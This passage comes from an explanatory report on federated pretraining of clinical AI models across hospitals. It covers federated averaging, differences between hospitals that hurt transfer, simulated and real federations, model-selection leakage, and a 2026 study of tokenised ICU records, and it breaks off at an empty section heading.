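# Federated pretraining of clinical models across hospitals: robustness, privacy and cost

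## What is federated pretraining, and what leaves each hospital?

In federated pretraining, several hospitals train one general clinical model together while each keeps its patient records and images on its own computers. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy, which is a long list of numbers, to a central computer that combines the copies into one. Hospitals can then adapt the shared model to particular jobs, such as predicting which intensive care patients will need a ventilator or outlining a tumour on a brain scan.

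Federated pretraining exists because one hospital has too few patients of most kinds. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) studied 122,251 intensive care stays from three American health systems and counted how often twelve complications and treatments occurred after the first day. Dangerously low blood sodium occurred in 0.2% of stays. At that rate, the University of Chicago Medical Center's 22,000 stays over seven years would include about 44 cases, and the researchers must set some of those aside for testing. Many hospitals together may have many patients, but Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that separate health systems hold the records and cannot easily combine them. The obstacles include privacy rules, cost and disputes over who owns the data. Medical data fall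 under a special legal regime, according to the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025). Models also need varied data, because a model trained at one hospital often does worse at another.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining means training a model on large amounts of unlabelled data, which no clinician has marked with the right answers. The training program hides part of the data and scores the model's guess at the hidden part, so the model learns general patterns before developers adapt it to a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. A foundation model is a pretrained model that developers intend to adapt to many tasks. Pretraining is attractive in medicine because labelling takes experts' time, and a pretrained model should need fewer labels.

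For health records, the usual training objective is to predict the next event. Burkhart and colleagues turned each hospital stay into a sequence of tokens in order of time, one per event, such as ordering an albumin test or transferring out of the emergency department. They sorted the values of each numerical measurement into ten bins of equal size, so that a single token can mean "arterial oxygen saturation, lowest tenth". The vocabulary has 1,344 tokens. Given a patient's sequence up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the event that came next. To predict well, the model has to learn patterns in illness and in care, including the habits of the staff who order the tests.

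For images, a common objective is to reconstruct hidden parts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, used 164,707 three-dimensional brain scans. They took a cube of 160 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a side from each scan, divided it into 1,000 blocks, hid half of them and trained the model to fill them in. The score is the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed brightness of the hidden voxels. Visible voxels are excluded, so copying them does not improve the score. The model has an encoder, which turns a scan into a compact description, and a decoder, which reconstructs the scan from that description. After pretraining, the researchers discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

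The two studies used their pretrained models differently. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, attaching a new output layer to the encoder and training all the parameters further on labelled scans for each task. Burkhart and colleagues left the pretrained model unchanged. They gave it the first 24 hours of each stay and fitted a simple logistic regression to its internal representation of those hours for each of the twelve outcomes. This tests more directly what pretraining contributed, because the pretrained model receives no further training.

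### One round of federated averaging

Nearly all of this work rests on an algorithm from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named it federated averaging, or FedAvg. It needs a server, which is the computer that does the combining, and a set of participants, which the technical literature calls clients and which here are hospitals. Training proceeds in rounds:

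1. The server sends the current shared model to the hospitals. At the very start its parameters may be random numbers, or they may come from an earlier model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own data. It takes a small batch of records, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error on that batch (this direction is the gradient), moves every parameter a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch.
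3. Each hospital sends its changed model back, or sends only the change, which is called the update.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to hospitals with more data. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round begins.

The averaging step is a single formula, which the server applies to every parameter separately:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the value hospital k returned, nₖ is the number of patients at hospital k, and n is the total across all hospitals. Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for one parameter. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.20. A plain average would have been 0.23, which is higher because it gives the largest hospital's value of 0.1 less weight.

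The weights nₖ/n are chosen so that averaging can reproduce a step of training on the pooled data. Let Fₖ be the model's average error on hospital k's patients. The average error over all patients is then Σₖ (nₖ/n) · Fₖ, and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the hospitals' gradients gₖ. If every hospital starts from the shared model w and takes one step of size η using all its data, hospital k arrives at w − η · gₖ. The weighted average of these results is w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ, which is exactly the model that one step on the pooled data would have produced.

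FedAvg instead lets each hospital take many steps before the server averages. With batches of 100 patients and one pass through the data, the three hospitals in the example would take 10, 30 and 60 steps in a round. The result only approximates pooled training, and the hospitals' copies of the model can drift apart where their patients differ. But the hospitals communicate much less often. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a version that communicates after every step.

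Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made less error on the full set of training images than either network alone. Networks that start differently may use the same parameter for different things. The server therefore sends every hospital the same model at the start of each round.

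Training settings vary a good deal between studies. Burkhart and colleagues ran their main comparison over ten rounds, with each of three health systems training on a tenth of its data per round. Yu and colleagues ran 150 rounds across 42 sites, and every site took 200 steps per round regardless of its size.

### What crosses the hospital's wall

Each hospital mostly sends out model parameters. The model of Burkhart and colleagues has 76.9 million of them, and each site sends and receives that many numbers in every round. With FedAvg, each hospital also shares its number of patients, which determines its weight in the average.

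Some methods send more than this. In the design of Yu and colleagues, each site also sends summaries of its scans, block by block. These record how badly the local model still reconstructs each region of the brain and how much that region varies with age among the site's patients. The server uses them, instead of patient counts, to set the weights, and also to steer which blocks the sites hide in the next round. The summaries are statistics about a hospital's patients, though they contain no individual scans. Preparing the data can also require hospitals to share information. Burkhart and colleagues built their vocabulary and set the boundaries of their ten bins using records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, then applied both unchanged to the other two health systems. In a working federation, the vocabulary and boundaries would have to be sent to the other sites too. *From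 Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities*, a review of federated learning in healthcare by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), lists further variants in which hospitals send only some of the parameters, or send the model's predictions instead.

At the end the shared model itself goes to every hospital, and to anyone else to whom the hospitals choose to release it.

The records, scans, clinical notes and labels stay at each hospital. This reduces what others can see, but it does not make the exchanged data anonymous. The European Union cautions against assuming that either this data or the finished model is anonymous, because an attacker may be able to infer something about individual patients from them.

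### Pretraining, supervised training and fine-tuning across hospitals

FedAvg works with almost any training objective, so the word "federated" covers quite different kinds of projects. In federated supervised training, the hospitals start with labels and train a model for one task. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) did this in *Federated learning in medicine*, using brain scans on which experts had already outlined the tumours. They divided a public collection by the ten institutions that had contributed to it, and the federated model reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on the pooled scans.

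In federated fine-tuning, the hospitals start with a model that somebody else has already pretrained and adapt it together. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) does this with a parameter-efficient method, which changes only a small set of parameters, so the hospitals have much less to send. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Federated Foundation Models Towards Biomedical Healthcare* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods ranging from training a foundation model from scratch to adjusting only the prompts that go into it.

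Federated pretraining uses unlabelled data to produce a general-purpose model. It usually takes far more data and computing than federated supervised training or fine-tuning, and each hospital has to send out every parameter. A good result from supervised training on a few hundred scans is therefore weak evidence that pretraining will work equally well. Hospitals can combine the stages, for example by pretraining together and then fine-tuning separately on their own labels.

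### Four measures of accuracy

ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

PR-AUC is a model's average precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) across all levels of recall (the share of true cases it catches). Random guessing scores about the same as the outcome's frequency, so it would score 0.002 for the low-sodium cases above.

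Balanced accuracy is the share of patients in each group that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the groups. With two groups, healthy and sick, a model that classifies everyone as healthy scores 50%, even if 95% of the patients are healthy.

The Dice score measures how closely a model's outline on an image matches an expert's. It is twice the area (or volume) where the two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas (or volumes), and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

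### Early history

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg for mobile phones, which are very numerous, often offline and slow to upload, whereas a federation of hospitals has few members, each with a lot of data. Sheller and colleagues were the first to evaluate it on medical data, using brain tumour scans. Early in 2020, *Federated pretraining and fine tuning of BERT using clinical notes* (Liu and Miller, 2020) extended federated pretraining to a clinical language model. Liu and Miller started from BERT, which Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and continued its pretraining on discharge summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess. They divided the patients at random into five groups, treated each group as a hospital, and averaged the five models with the formula above. The benefit levelled off after about ten rounds. They tested the result on a 2010 benchmark in which a model marks phrases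 in a note that name things such as medical problems. After ordinary fine-tuning on pooled labels, BERT without clinical pretraining had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.784, compared with 0.820 after federated pretraining and 0.858 after pooled pretraining. Federated pretraining therefore achieved roughly half the gain of pooled pretraining. On a similar benchmark from 2012, all three versions scored between 0.728 and 0.741, too close together to show much about their relative merits. Liu and Miller also acknowledge that some of the benchmark text overlaps with their pretraining notes, which may have distorted the scores.

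### Simulated and real federations

Liu and Miller split one hospital's notes among five simulated hospitals. In a simulated federation like this, researchers hold all the data in one place and imitate the exchange of models. In a real federation, separate institutions keep their own data and train across their firewalls.

Simulated federations differ in how closely they resemble real ones. A random split like Liu and Miller's produces simulated hospitals that are nearly identical, which makes averaging easier than it would be across real hospitals. Splitting by original institution, as Sheller and colleagues did, is more realistic because it keeps the differences between hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues also kept these differences by using three health systems with their own patients and ways of working, but the researchers had brought the records together for the experiment. Yu and colleagues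 likewise state that their 42-site federation was simulated.

Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose that every study report its level on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 is training at one institution. Level 1 uses a single dataset split artificially, as in Liu and Miller's experiment, and level 2 uses data from several sites that is centralised and then divided again, as in the study by Burkhart and colleagues. Real federation starts at level 3, where institutions keep their data and share only model updates, though much of the setup is still manual. Level 4 adds standard data formats and more automation, and at level 5 training runs continuously inside live clinical systems.

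Few studies reach level 3. Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 612 articles and found a real-life application in 5.2% of them. Li, Xu and colleagues, who included work up to May 2024, counted 10 real deployments among 107 studies. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a systematic review, lists a higher share, 9 of 22 studies, as using real data from several sites, but this category is looser because a researcher can hold such data on one computer.

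Santos and Keane attribute the shortage mainly to governance and infrastructure. Institutions normally have to sign formal agreements even when no raw data move, and each needs its own computing hardware, a secure network connection and IT support. Many health systems do not have these yet. A simulation needs none of them, only permission to use the data.

Simulation also lets researchers measure what federated training loses, by comparing the federated model with one trained on the pooled data. Hospitals that could pool their data would have less reason to federate, so most real federations can only compare the shared model with the models each hospital can train alone. Burkhart and colleagues note that researchers can rarely run both federated and pooled training in the same setting. They could do so because the three institutions had agreed to centralise their records for the experiment.

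## Why do clinical models do worse at a new hospital, and does training at several hospitals help?

A model trained at one hospital usually loses accuracy at another, and the loss can be large. In *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, Sarma, Harmon and colleagues (2021) measured this loss in models that outline the prostate on MRI scans. Three American institutions, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), SUNY Upstate and the National Cancer Institute, each trained a model on 80 of their own patients. The models reached Dice scores between 0.883 and 0.925 on patients from the institution that trained them, and between 0.575 and 0.887 on patients from the other two. The UCLA model lost the most, falling from 0.883 on UCLA patients to 0.575 on SUNY Upstate patients. The SUNY model lost less at UCLA, falling from 0.906 to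 0.768.

The transfer penalty is the drop in a clinical model's performance at a new hospital. It comes from distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use.

### How hospitals differ

Hospitals treat different patients. Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, compared five collections totaling 610,000 radiographs from Vietnam, the United States and Spain. The average age ranged from 47 in one American collection to 60 in another. Illness also changes how staff take the radiograph. Intensive care patients are X-rayed in bed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger, while outpatients stand and are X-rayed from back to front. All the Vietnamese radiographs were taken from back to front, but 84.5% of those in CheXpert, one of the American collections,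 were taken from front to back.

Diseases and outcomes also occur at different rates at different hospitals. Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears on 4.1% of the Vietnamese radiographs and 41.3% of those in CheXpert. Suppose a model catches 90% of effusions and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients at both places. Its ROC-AUC would be the same in both, but 86% of its alarms would be correct at the CheXpert rate and only 28% at the Vietnamese rate. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutes trained to predict how much oxygen support a patient will need. The share of patients who had tested positive for COVID-19 ranged from 4.9% at one institute to 100% at six others, according to the study's supplement.

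Equipment and computer systems also differ between hospitals. In the prostate study, SUNY Upstate's scans had slices 3 mm thick and UCLA's had slices of 1.5 mm. The National Cancer Institute scanned half its patients with a receiver coil in the rectum. In health records, two hospitals may file the same blood test under different codes. A model trained at one will not recognise the other's code if it reads each code as a separate token. Burkhart and colleagues avoided this by converting all three health systems' records to the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format before training.

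Care habits are harder to standardise. Whether a test result appears in a record depends on the tests a clinic can afford, its paperwork and its clinicians' preferences (Trottet, Doenz and colleagues, 2026, *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*). For example, lactate is a blood test that helps doctors judge how dangerous an infection is. Suppose that at two hospitals 10 of every 100 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors at the first hospital order the test only when they are worried, which they are for 9 of the 10 patients with sepsis and 9 of the other 90. Half of the tested patients there have sepsis, so having a result at all is a strong warning sign. The second hospital tests everyone on admission, so patients with a result have the same 10% risk as everyone else. A model that learned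 at the first hospital to treat having a result as a warning sign would raise far too many alarms at the second.

Labelling rules can also differ between datasets. People labelled the Vietnamese radiographs by hand, while software extracted the labels for the three American collections from written reports. Part of the apparent drop in performance on a new dataset may therefore come from differences in labelling.

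### When a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Differences between hospitals cause more trouble when a model can identify which hospital a patient came from. Sheller and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues, who found that imaging models could rely on subtle traces of the institution instead of signs of disease. Such models did well on new patients from the same institution but poorly on patients from elsewhere.

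The effusion figures show how much a model can gain this way. Consider a model that recognises only the source of each image, tested on equal numbers of radiographs from CheXpert and the Vietnamese collection. It would give every CheXpert image the same high score and every Vietnamese image the same low one. About 91% of the images with an effusion would come from CheXpert, against 38% of those without one. The model's ROC-AUC on the mixture would therefore be 0.5 + (0.91 − 0.38) / 2, or about 0.77, though it has learned nothing about lungs. Within either collection alone, its ROC-AUC would be 0.5.

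A model trained by federated averaging can still learn to rely on features that identify the hospital, because these can lower its average error just as they do in pooled training. *GEN-Guard* (Alekseenko, Mascagni and Padoy, 2026) describes many such features in videos of operations. The surgeon's technique, the instruments and the camera settings all leave traces that together form an "institutional fingerprint". The paper cites an earlier federated model for recognising the stages of gallbladder surgery, whose F1 score was 65.8 out of 100 at the participating hospitals and 42.9 at an outside one.

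### Why broader pretraining might help

Training on data from several hospitals should reduce the drop in performance at a new one. Sarma and colleagues note that neural networks do best on inputs similar to those they trained on, so a model trained on both thick and thin slices is more likely to work with a new scanner. Varied data also weaken some shortcuts. If the training data include both hospitals in the lactate example, the presence of a result predicts sepsis less well, and the model is more likely to learn to use the measured value. This helps only to the extent that the model cannot identify the hospital and learn a separate rule for each.

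Pretraining may also help because its features are not tied to one label. A model trained only to detect effusions can use any feature that separates the labelled groups, which may include signs of which hospital an image came from. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of an image also has to represent the ribs, heart and lungs, and those features may still be useful when the scanner or the task changes. But this training also rewards learning image noise or one hospital's ordering habits, because they help predict what is hidden.

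The evidence for self-supervised pretraining, in which the training targets come from the data themselves, is favourable but hard to combine. In *A survey of the impact of self-supervised pretraining for diagnostic tasks*, VanBerlo, Hoey and Wong (2024) reviewed 124 studies of X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound that compared a pretrained model with a baseline, such as training from scratch or starting from a model pretrained on photographs. For chest X-rays, researchers reported better accuracy, less need for labels and better results on outside data. However, their pretraining and testing methods differed so much that VanBerlo and colleagues found direct comparison difficult, even where the studies used public data. Far fewer studies covered ultrasound than the other types of imaging.

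Theoretical work covered by the survey supports the benefit only under certain conditions, chiefly that the pretraining task suits the labels used later. The survey's search ended in November 2022. It also excluded preprints, so it may overstate the benefit if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. In 2026, Burkhart and colleagues still called features that transfer between hospitals the main open challenge for health records.

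### Federated models at hospitals outside the federation

The largest body of evidence on how clinical models perform at new hospitals comes from federated supervised training. These studies test whether training on varied data helps, but not whether features learned without labels help.

Sheller and colleagues' 2020 simulation is one of the few studies to compare single-institution, federated and pooled training on patients from new hospitals. The ten participating institutions had between 4 and 88 patients each, 210 in total. The researchers tested the tumour-outlining models on 18 patients from Washington University in St. Louis and 29 from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, neither of which had supplied training data. Models trained at single institutions averaged Dice scores of 0.666 and 0.705 at the two hospitals, respectively. The federated model scored 0.771 and 0.820, and the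 pooled model 0.782 and 0.828, so federation gave most of the benefit of pooling. But the federated model had scored 0.857 on the participating institutions' own validation patients, so training at ten institutions reduced the drop in performance at new hospitals without removing it.

Sarma and colleagues trained a model in a real federation of three institutions, which deliberately did not standardise their scanning or outlining. On 343 scans from a public collection, the federated model scored 0.889, compared with 0.812 to 0.872 for the single-institution models. It beat the best of these by only 0.017, and it had three times as many training patients.

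EXAM was a much larger real federation, with 16,148 cases from 20 institutes on four continents. The model combined a patient's first chest X-ray with vital signs, laboratory results and age. For predictions 24 hours ahead, the institutes' own models had an average ROC-AUC of 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 across all the institutes. The federated model averaged 0.920. Dayan and colleagues describe the increase from 0.667 to 0.920 as a 38% improvement in generalisability, but all 20 institutes had helped to train the federated model, so this comparison doesn't show how well it works at a new hospital.

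EXAM was also tested at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training. Its average AUC there was 0.944 for predictions 24 hours ahead and 0.924 for 72 hours ahead, better than its average at the training sites. At the largest of the three, it identified 95% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours and correctly ruled out 88.2% of the others. However, five of the training sites were in the Boston area, so the new hospitals may have resembled them, and the study provides less evidence about hospitals in other countries.

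Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used data from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, at 71 sites on six continents. They trained on data from 65 sites, 16 of which supplied it through a public collection, and kept the other six sites, with 590 of the patients, out of training. At those six sites, the final model's Dice scores were higher than the starting model's by 15% for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole affected area. The starting model had trained on only 231 public cases, so these gains show how much a far larger training set can help, but not how the federated model would compare with one trained on pooled data.

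More sites did not always help. An intermediate model trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites did about as well on outside patients as the final model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pati and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model was already within the range of disagreement between human experts, which leaves little room for measurable improvement. Models trained separately at the four largest sites and then combined also did about as well as the final model, but they had all started from the public model, which had already been trained on data from 16 sites.

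### Variety or quantity?

A federation has both more patients and more kinds of patient than one hospital, so most of these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues separated them in a simulated federation. They left out one of their five collections, trained a federated model on 15,000 radiographs from each of the other four, and compared it with models trained on 60,000 radiographs from a single collection. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over seven labels, including pneumonia and "no abnormality", for a standard convolutional network.

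| Collection left out for testing | Models trained on one collection (60,000 images) | Federated model (4 × 15,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | 0.846 to 0.869 | 0.870 |
| ChestX-ray14, United States | 0.707 to 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert, United States | 0.730 to 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-CXR, United States | 0.745 to 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.804 to 0.824 | 0.828 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the federated model beat most of the single-collection models but not always the best one. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR, an intensive care collection, scored higher on CheXpert than the federated model (0.765 against 0.745). Results with a second type of network, a vision transformer, were similarly mixed. Training on varied sources is still useful in practice because a hospital cannot know in advance which single source will suit it, and the federated model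 was never more than 0.02 below the best. When trained on all the available data, the federated model was significantly better than every single-collection model at every left-out site, but it had also trained on more images than they had.

At the participating hospitals, the quantity of training data mattered more. The Vietnamese collection, with 15,000 training images, gained most from federation, and its ROC-AUC rose from 0.887 to 0.944. MIMIC-CXR, with 170,153 images, gained nothing. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, found the same pattern in 21 Brazilian hospitals, where the significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A large hospital may therefore gain little for its own patients by joining, even if its data improve the shared model for others.

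### Can a federated model beat a pooled one?

Trottet and colleagues report an exception to the usual order. They used records of children's visits to clinics in Tanzania and Rwanda, where health workers followed a decision-support program called ePOCT+. In a simulated federation, they trained a model on 30 facilities with at most 500 patients each and tested it on 18 randomly chosen facilities that were kept out of training. The model predicts eight diagnoses, such as malaria and pneumonia, from up to 30 variables.

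The model consists of small networks, one for each variable and one for each diagnosis. It keeps a running summary of the patient, starting from a list of zeros. The networks for the recorded variables update the summary, in random order during training, and the diagnosis networks then turn it into probabilities. If a clinic did not run a test, the model skips that test's network instead of guessing the value. The server averages each network across the clinics that trained it. This design suits clinics with different care habits, since each needs only the networks for the variables it records.

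At the 18 outside facilities, the federated modular model had an average PR-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for a conventional federated network. Both did better there than the modular model trained on pooled data, although the two versions of the modular model had performed about equally at the training facilities.

Trottet and colleagues suggest two causes for the federated model's advantage. Their server gave every facility equal weight, while pooled training gives more influence to facilities with more patients and may fit their peculiarities. Averaging also adds noise to training, which can make a model less likely to fit details that do not carry over to new facilities. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Training a pooled model with equal weight for each facility would help, because if it matched the federated model, the advantage would come from the weighting rather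 than from federation.

Every facility also used the same software, whose rules partly determined which tests staff recorded and which diagnosis counted as correct. This made the outside facilities more alike than ordinary hospitals would be.

Other comparisons favour pooling. In Sheller and colleagues' study, the pooled model did slightly better than the federated one at both outside hospitals. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) compares models that judge from dental X-rays whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the canal carrying the jaw's main nerve. Pooled training did best, federated training came second, and models trained at a single site did well there but failed elsewhere. The test patients came from the participating sites, so the results show how much performance is lost without pooling more than how well the models would do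 at a new clinic. On this evidence, federated training usually beats training at one hospital and comes close to pooling, but whether it can reliably beat pooling at new hospitals remains open.

### The validation trap

Even a good federation can release the wrong model, because training produces a new shared model in every round and someone has to choose which to keep. Usually, each hospital sets aside some of its own patients and scores every round's model on them. The server averages the scores, and the researchers keep the model with the highest average.

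The patients set aside were not used in training, but the same staff treated them and the same machines scanned them. A model that has learned the participating hospitals' fingerprints will score well on these patients and may do worse elsewhere. Alekseenko and colleagues call this performance leakage. In symbols, the usual method picks the round t that maximises

(1/K) · Σₖ Sₖ(t)

where K is the number of participating hospitals and Sₖ(t) is the score of round t's model at hospital k. What a new hospital needs is the round that maximises S_new(t), its own score. Leakage occurs when the two rounds differ.

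They tested for it with 180 videos of gallbladder operations from five centres and 1,537 images of bowel polyps from six. In each run they kept one hospital out of training, chose a round in the usual way, and checked whether the left-out hospital would have chosen the same one. In 38 of 46 runs (82.6%), it would have chosen a different round. The two choices were 2.6 rounds apart on average and eight at most.

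The 82.6% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts every mismatch, however small the difference in accuracy. Each run had ten rounds, and two rounds picked at random would differ 90% of the time and be 3.3 rounds apart on average. The usual method was therefore only a little better than chance at finding the round that worked best for the left-out hospital. But part of the disagreement may be noise, because neighbouring rounds can be almost equally good and results from a single hospital with few test cases rank the rounds unreliably.

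GEN-Guard tries to recover the lost performance by training a small add-on network that adjusts the usual model towards the one chosen using data from the left-out hospital, mainly on cases where the two models disagree. Alekseenko and colleagues report that F1 scores rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points out of 100 at another hospital, which had played no part in training or selection. Gains reached 3.3 points at the left-out hospital, but its data had helped to choose the model, so this was not an independent test. The improvement at the untouched hospital combines the effects of better selection and the add-on network, and in the surgery experiments it was smaller than the variation between runs. The problem is real, but these experiments suggest that it usually lowers scores by a few points.

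### Holding out whole hospitals

The remedy is to divide the hospitals, not just their patients, into three groups. One group trains the model, a second helps choose which training round's model to use, and a third tests the chosen model once. In a real federation, this doesn't require moving any more patient data, because the server can send candidate models to the held-out hospitals and receive only the models' scores.

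Studies often omit one of these groups. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) lists how earlier studies of federated prediction from health records chose their final models. Lee and Shin, for instance, kept the model from the last round and tested it on one hospital's data, split randomly into three, so their test could not show whether the model does worse at a new hospital. Pati and colleagues kept six sites out of training but used part of those sites' data to compare ten candidate models, so their outside test was not fully independent. Competitions have begun to separate training and test hospitals. Entrants to the FedSurg challenge, described in *Federated Learning for Surgical Vision in Appendicitis Classification* (2025), had to classify videos from a surgical centre that had supplied no training data.

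Patients at held-out hospitals no longer help improve the model. When there are few hospitals, researchers can leave out a different one in each training run and average the results, as Sheller and colleagues did. Rotating both the selection hospital and the test hospital takes more runs. Ten hospitals would need 45, one for each possible pair left out. That may be practical for a small tumour-outlining model but not for a large pretrained one. Federations that pretrain are more likely to fix one or two outside hospitals at the start.

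The choice of those hospitals limits what the test can show. Testing on a thousand patients from one outside hospital measures performance there precisely, but it covers only one new hospital. Pati and colleagues' six test sites had expected to join late, and EXAM's three were close to many of its training sites. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* reports that models that outline brain tumours still do worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. A federation that hopes to serve such hospitals needs to include some of them in its test group.

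## What has federated pretraining gained on health records?

So far, federated pretraining on health records has mainly helped hospitals that have little data of their own. The best evidence is the 2026 study by Burkhart and colleagues, who used 122,251 intensive care stays to compare models trained at one hospital, by federation and on pooled records. Their results bear on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether what a model learns at one hospital remains useful at another, whether adding hospitals improves the model, and whether federated training is less accurate than pooling.

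The stays came from two Chicago systems, the University of Chicago Medical Center (22,000) and Northwestern Medicine (65,756), and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (34,495). The researchers used the first stay of each adult who reached intensive care within a day and remained in hospital for more than 24 hours. They used 70% of each hospital's patients for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. In Chicago they tested on the most recent patients, so those tests also covered changes over time. The Beth Israel database randomly shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy, so the researchers split its patients at random.

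### From a hospital stay to a sequence of tokens

A tokenised record model treats a hospital stay much as a language model treats a sentence. Burkhart and colleagues begin each stay with a start marker and tokens for age, sex, race, ethnicity and type of admission. Tokens for the events of the stay follow, and a laboratory test produces one token when a clinician orders it and another when the result arrives. The sequence ends with the patient's discharge destination and an end marker. Of the 1,344 tokens in the vocabulary, 474 stand for laboratory results, 516 for drug doses and 88 for vital signs and similar measurements.

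Hospitals differ in how much they record. In the first 24 hours, the average test patient's record contained 652 tokens at the University of Chicago, 538 at Northwestern and 355 at Beth Israel.

The researchers also inserted a token at the first occurrence of each event they later tested, such as the start of mechanical ventilation. Pretraining therefore trained the models to predict some of the tested outcomes. The models may be less useful for outcomes without such tokens.

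During pretraining, the penalty for each event is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the event that came next. An event with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The researchers computed each hospital model's average penalty on 5,000 stays from every hospital. Each model had its lowest penalty on stays from its own hospital. The Beth Israel model had the highest average penalty, which fits the fact that its records start in 2008, ten years before the others.

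Long stays have more influence on training because they contain more events to predict. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, using the wider Beth Israel database. A common method joins all patients' sequences end to end and cuts the result into fixed-length windows, so a patient with ten times as many events gets about ten times as much weight. Placidi and colleagues sorted patients by sequence length before joining them, sampled the windows so that patients could count more equally, and stopped the model from using one patient's events to predict another's. With the same records and model design, PR-AUC rose by 2.7% in relative terms and the F1 score by 9.3%. Burkhart and colleagues also packed stays end to end, so their results may depend partly on choices like these.

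### Why the hospitals first needed a common format

Federated averaging combines models one parameter at a time, so each parameter has to serve the same purpose at every hospital. Each token has its own parameters, which represent it inside the model. If token 500 meant a potassium result at one hospital and a sodium result at another, the server would average two unrelated representations into one that suited neither. The hospitals therefore have to agree on a list of tokens before the first round.

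The Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format, or CLIF, made that possible. Experts at each health system mapped its codes for tests, drugs and vital signs to a shared set of categories, which takes considerable work. More general formats often record ventilator settings and infusion rates inconsistently, according to an earlier study by the same group, *Foundation models for electronic health records* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025).

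Broad categories lose some clinical detail. The 2025 study gives the example of potassium, which laboratories can measure in whole blood or in serum. Knowing which was used can help a doctor tell a falsely high result from a life-threatening one, but the format gives both measurements the same token.

A common format also does not remove differences in the values themselves. Because the 2026 study set its bin boundaries on Beth Israel's records, a token for the "lowest tenth" of a measurement means the lowest tenth in Boston, and it may cover far more or less than a tenth of patients in Chicago. For some measurements, the three hospitals' values fell into the bins in very different proportions. Beth Israel is also not an entirely new hospital even for a model trained only in Chicago, because its patients' records were used to define the tokens.

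### The classifier on top

The pretrained model's last internal layer describes the first 24 hours of a stay with 1,024 values, h₁ to h₁₀₂₄. For each outcome, the logistic regression on top computes the risk as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄))).

Fitting chooses b and the weights w so that the predicted risks match the labelled outcomes as well as possible.

The twelve outcomes were death, dialysis, mechanical ventilation, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), anaemia, a very fast heartbeat, and high or low values of potassium, sodium and blood pressure. The task was to predict whether each outcome would occur after the first 24 hours in patients who had not already had it. Ventilation was the most common, occurring in 28% of patients, and low sodium was the rarest, at 0.2%.

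The researchers compared this approach with two conventional methods that had no pretraining. One was a logistic regression that used whether each token appeared in the first day. The other was LightGBM, which used a count of each token. LightGBM is a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

### Accuracy at the home hospital and elsewhere

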